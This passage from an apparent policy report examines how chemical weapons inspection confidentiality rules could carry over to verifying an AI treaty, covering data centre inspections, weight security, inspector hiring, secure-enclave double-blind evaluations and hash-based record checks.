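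The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. Concern about commercial secrets was only one reason. US officials also thought the inspections would not catch a determined cheat, since a small laboratory can quickly grow a dangerous quantity of a germ and then clean its equipment. They feared that visits would expose American defences against biological attack, and that the protocol would weaken controls on biotechnology exports, which several developing countries wanted to loosen.

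Stronger secrecy rules alone would therefore probably not have saved the protocol. But the episode suggests that copying the Annex's wording may not be enough to reassure AI companies. The chemical industry had backed the Chemical Weapons Convention, whereas the drug industry opposed the protocol, which gave the US government another reason to reject it.

### Audits of companies

Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments begin by overseeing AI laboratories directly, while they build an international inspectorate for the longer term. Secrets are easier to protect in an audit within one country. The company can sign a confidentiality contract with the auditor and sue if the auditor breaks it, a remedy that chemical companies do not have against the OPCW. The company also does not have to show anything to foreign officials. However, foreign governments may not believe the result.

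*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside experts check leading companies' safety and security claims, using deep but secure access to non-public information. It argues that publishing more cannot replace this access, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many of the relevant details confidential. It defines four levels of assurance, from a limited audit of one system to continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Higher levels give outsiders more reason to believe the result but require the company to show the auditors more.

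The paper draws on work by Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne, who argue that evaluations of private AI systems need to protect both sides. The company wants to hide its model, and the evaluator wants to hide the test questions so that the company cannot train the model to pass them. Chemical inspectors have less need to hide their methods, because a factory that knows how they will analyse a sample still has to remove the chemical to pass.

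How much an auditor has to see depends on what the audit is checking. For national regulation, Belfield suggests anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. These reports need not reveal what the chips are computing. Independent safety tests would require access to the model, and perhaps to its weights. A regulator could therefore check for secret training runs while learning fairly little, but would need to learn much more to judge whether a finished model is dangerous.

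Scher goes further and proposes full-time auditors inside the organisations most likely to do banned research. The precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Those inspectors work for the plant's own government, whereas Scher's auditors would come from the body that verifies the international agreement, and under the MIRI draft they would come from the United States and China. A resident auditor also learns more than a visiting inspector, because someone who spends months in a laboratory hears which experiments failed and what the researchers plan to try next.

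## Would the same rules protect model weights and training methods?

The OPCW's Confidentiality Annex best protects secrets that can stay on site and that nobody can memorize. Some AI secrets meet these conditions much better than others.

### An imagined data centre inspection

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the limit in both draft treaties, and inspectors visit a data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The company says it spent the past month answering customers' requests and did no large training runs. This example is hypothetical, and so are the classifications in the table, because no AI treaty has adopted the OPCW's three levels.

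| Item | What inspectors must learn | Can it stay on site? | What a leak would cost | Likely level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How many chips the site has, and of what type | The serial numbers can, but other governments need the total | Rivals learn how much computing power the company has | Restricted |
| Utilisation records | Whether enough chips worked together for long enough to exceed the limit | Yes, if inspectors can take a summary | Rivals learn when the company trains models and when a run fails | Protected |
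| Training code | Whether a suspicious job was what the company says | Yes | Rivals can copy the company's methods | Highly Protected |
| Model weights | Usually nothing, if the treaty only limits training | Yes | A thief gets the whole model | Highly Protected |

Utilisation records are hard to limit because a monthly average could easily hide a short run. At full speed, 10,000 of these chips reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 28 hours, or 4 percent of a month. The inspectors therefore need records for each hour and each group of chips. The Annex's rule of minimum information allows these records because the check would fail without them. But hourly records also show when the company started or abandoned an experiment.

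If the records show 2,000 chips working closely together for ten days, the inspectors will want to know why. They could read the job's code on a company screen, as chemical inspectors read a flow diagram at the plant, and leave with only an estimate of how much computing the job used.

Inspectors would not need the weights for any of this. If the treaty also banned dangerous models, somebody would have to test the finished model, but they could do much of that by sending it questions and reading the answers while it runs on the company's machines. This is a good reply to companies that fear inspections mainly because of theft. It also suggests that the MIRI draft goes further than necessary in letting the coalition request checkpoints.

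### How AI secrets differ from chemical ones

Weights are easier to steal than a chemical process. An ordinary 10-gigabit network connection can transfer a trillion-parameter model, which takes up about a terabyte, in less than 15 minutes. The thief then has a working product, whereas someone who steals a flow diagram still has to build a plant.

An inspector's memory is the one thing the OPCW cannot search at the gate, but it is no threat to model weights because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. If inspectors bring in no devices of their own and the company controls the network, they have no obvious way to take the model with them. The OPCW's rules on contaminated equipment would suit this problem well, since a laptop that had been connected to the company's network could stay on site.

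Training methods have the opposite problem. The code may be long, but the valuable idea in it may take only two sentences to explain. An inspector who reads that a company halved its training costs by changing the order of its data can repeat that to others from memory.

Sometimes the evidence inspectors need is itself secret. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, gives an example of a rule countries might adopt, which would prohibit developers from building advanced models whose reasoning people cannot read. To check compliance, an inspector would have to learn how a model reasons, which may be what its developer wants to hide. The Annex's ban on recording incidental information would not protect this secret, because the information is relevant to compliance. Under the OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality, the developer's government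 could not keep it out of the preliminary findings either.

According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, chemical inspectors can often check whether a substance is present, but AI inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which usually takes more information. AI also changes on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so an agreement about what inspectors may see at a particular site would soon need revising.

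The same paper also raises concerns about staff. Inspectors at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Even the best-paid inspector with those skills could nearly quadruple their salary by joining a competitor of a company they had inspected. The OPCW also limits service to seven years. Under the same limit, an AI inspector's obvious next employers would be the companies they had inspected or those companies' rivals.

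The five-year limit on former OPCW employees' secrecy agreements would probably be long enough for AI, since few training methods stay valuable that long. Enforcement is the bigger problem, because a former inspector can help a new employer just by knowing which approaches have failed elsewhere, without handing over a document or describing a secret. The Annex limits what former staff may disclose but not whom they may work for. An AI treaty could pay departing inspectors to wait a year or two before joining a developer, which would be expensive but would probably cost much less than losing an important method.

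### Daley's case against relying on promises

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that promises by inspectors are not enough, writing that "trust the inspector" is "not a security architecture". He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and a joint secretariat monitors them. Each government wants assurance about the other, but the access that provides it can also help a rival's spies.

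Daley's alternative is filterability, a monitoring system's ability to separate evidence of compliance from other secrets in a way the inspected party can check. The system would establish an agreed fact, such as whether a run exceeded the limit, and the inspected party could verify what the system had collected, kept and passed on.

The Annex does some of this, since the government gets copies of what chemical inspectors take away. But the ban on recording incidental information applies only after an inspector has seen something, and the government then has to trust the inspector. A filterable system would keep the information from reaching the inspector.

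The ban also does not cover secrets that someone later works out from relevant data. Suppose that summaries from the imagined data centre show 8,000 chips busy for a week, idle for two days, then busy again for three weeks. A rival might guess that a training run had failed and that the company had fixed the problem and restarted it. By adding satellite images, electricity use, job advertisements and published papers, the rival might estimate when the next model would be ready, even though each record looked harmless when the inspectors collected it. Daley points out that AI improves this kind of analysis, and that governments must also consider what future systems could find in the data they hand over today.

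Daley thinks these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying provides less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. The talks on banning nuclear tests are a precedent. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

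This cycle is plausible, but it depends on how much data the monitoring produces. Better analysis can extract a lot from years of hourly logs, but much less from a yearly yes-or-no answer. Daley wants designers to limit how long data is kept and to test what leaks when someone asks many questions or combines several sources. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley regards it as conjecture that filterability could work for a whole regime against a hostile state. He also notes that no such system can control what intelligence agencies learn by other means.

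### Hiding a model and a test from each other

Computer code can do some of an inspector's work without retaining what an inspector would remember. Both sides can examine a program in advance and confirm that it keeps and sends nothing beyond what the job requires, which they cannot do with a person (Harack 2026, *AI Verification*).

One way to run such a program is in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that hides data from the machine's operator. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. While the enclave runs, it encrypts everything in its memory with a temporary key, so someone who removed the memory could not read it. The chip also produces a signed hash of the software it is running. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash. Before outsiders send the enclave anything, they can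 therefore check that it is running the program they approved.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) reports that Google used an enclave to let outsiders test its model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Google wanted to keep the weights secret, and the testers wanted to hide their questions. One tester, the AI auditing research institute AVERI, used questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

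Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

1. One party starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no special access to what is inside.
2. Each party asks for the signed hash and checks the software.
3. The developer uploads its weights and the code that runs the model, and the tester uploads its questions and the code that scores the answers. Both uploads are encrypted.
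4. Each party reviews the other's code. A party may black out sections that contain trade secrets, but the software then checks that those sections use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
5. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whomever they agreed on. It then shuts down.

The pilot worked. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the model's responses. OpenMined, a non-profit, wrote the software that coordinated the exchange. Its earlier trial, run in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, put no real secrets at risk because it used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public dataset.

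The technical report gives no scores for Gemini, so it is evidence about the method, not the model's safety. It puts the extra computing at less than 5 percent, but that figure comes from Nvidia, not the pilot. The main burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

The testers still had to trust Google quite a lot. An enclave's guarantees fail if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together to break them, and here Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model. Google's own services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. The testers also could not inspect all the code that handled their questions, because Gemini relies on private Google software that would have taken too long to replace. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The pilot is therefore good evidence that cooperative organisations can use the method, but weaker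 evidence that the method would stop a developer determined to read the test.

Larger models will also be harder to test this way. The pilot used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model would need at least 13 H100s just to hold its weights, and the connections between them would need protection too. Trask and colleagues plan to try larger clusters next.

Harack thinks that today's enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on them against a serious attempt by the United States or China. Cankaya is more pessimistic about any shared processor. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing how its silicon is treated, without adding or moving any components. Such sabotage is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. A Chinese inspector and an American company would therefore each have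 good reason to doubt a chip from the other's country.

### Checking records without taking them away

Cankaya proposes a system in which neither government has to trust the other's chips. It relies on cryptographic commitments, which fix what a record contains without revealing it. Devices on the data centre's cables would calculate hashes of the traffic going in and out of the AI servers and send only the hashes to the inspecting side, called the verifier. The company would keep the records. A hash is typically 32 bytes, so the hashes of a million records take up 32 megabytes, however large the records are.

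Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks to check the records behind them. The company feeds these records into a small group of isolated computers inside its own data centre. The computers first recalculate the hashes, which would expose any altered record. They then repeat the recorded computation to see whether it gives the same output, and check whether the work was allowed. If everything is in order, the verifier learns only that the sample passed.

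This improves on the OPCW's practice of locking sensitive plans in a cabinet at the plant. The company still keeps the documents, but the verifier can tell remotely whether a document it checks is the original. Since the company cannot predict which records the verifier will choose, it has to keep all of them accurate.

There are at least three sets of isolated computers, built from different parts. The company's side trusts one set, the verifier another and a third party the last. All the sets do the same calculation, and no result leaves unless their results match. Simple glass splitters on the cables send the company a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so the company can see exactly what it is giving away. In Daley's terms, this part of the system would be filterable. Harack suggests running the checks instead in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee, but the company's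 records would then have to leave its premises.

Hashes provide no information about unmonitored chips. A country could run banned training in a hidden building, or connect a server in a way that bypasses the devices. Cankaya therefore also wants guards, cameras and occasional physical inspections. People would still enter the data centre, but they would have less reason to look at code. Cankaya hopes to keep the system's cost below 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 percent. The system is still only a design, and engineers have yet to build some of its parts.

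### What people still have to decide

Technology can ensure that only approved questions get answered, but governments have to decide which questions to approve. Giving the company a veto would let it block any question it would fail, but letting inspectors ask whatever they like would let them extract secrets from simple answers. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one training recipe among a million possibilities. Weights are much safer, because a trillion one-byte parameters contain eight trillion bits and each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit. A limit on the number of questions would therefore protect the weights easily, but it would have to be very strict to protect a training method.

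An AI treaty could list the permitted questions in advance. If a company objected to one, the inspectorate could overrule the objection after consultation, as OPCW inspectors can when a host disputes whether a fact is relevant.

Governments must also agree on who receives the answers. Sending every member only a "pass" would reveal very little, but a country that distrusted the inspectorate might want to know how it reached that result. No system can rule out having missed a violation, and as Daley argues, how much of that risk to accept is a political decision.

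Someone has to investigate when a check fails. Cankaya leaves investigations out of the design, but points out that a mismatched hash might come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in a computer's memory. The agreement would soon collapse if every fault led to an accusation, but the company could cheat safely if it could blame every fault on the equipment.

An AI inspectorate that copied the OPCW would have to investigate its own staff after a leak. If a company's weights appeared on a rival's servers, the suspects would include inspectors, the company's employees and foreign hackers, and much of the evidence would be in the company's access logs. The investigators would have to read those logs, but the company might reasonably hesitate to show more secrets to the organisation it suspected. The investigators would also have to work quickly, because someone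 can copy a model in minutes. The OPCW took about seven months to investigate the Douma leak. An AI inspectorate would probably need the power to suspend inspectors' access as soon as a company reported a leak, but a company with something to hide could then stop an inspection by reporting a leak.
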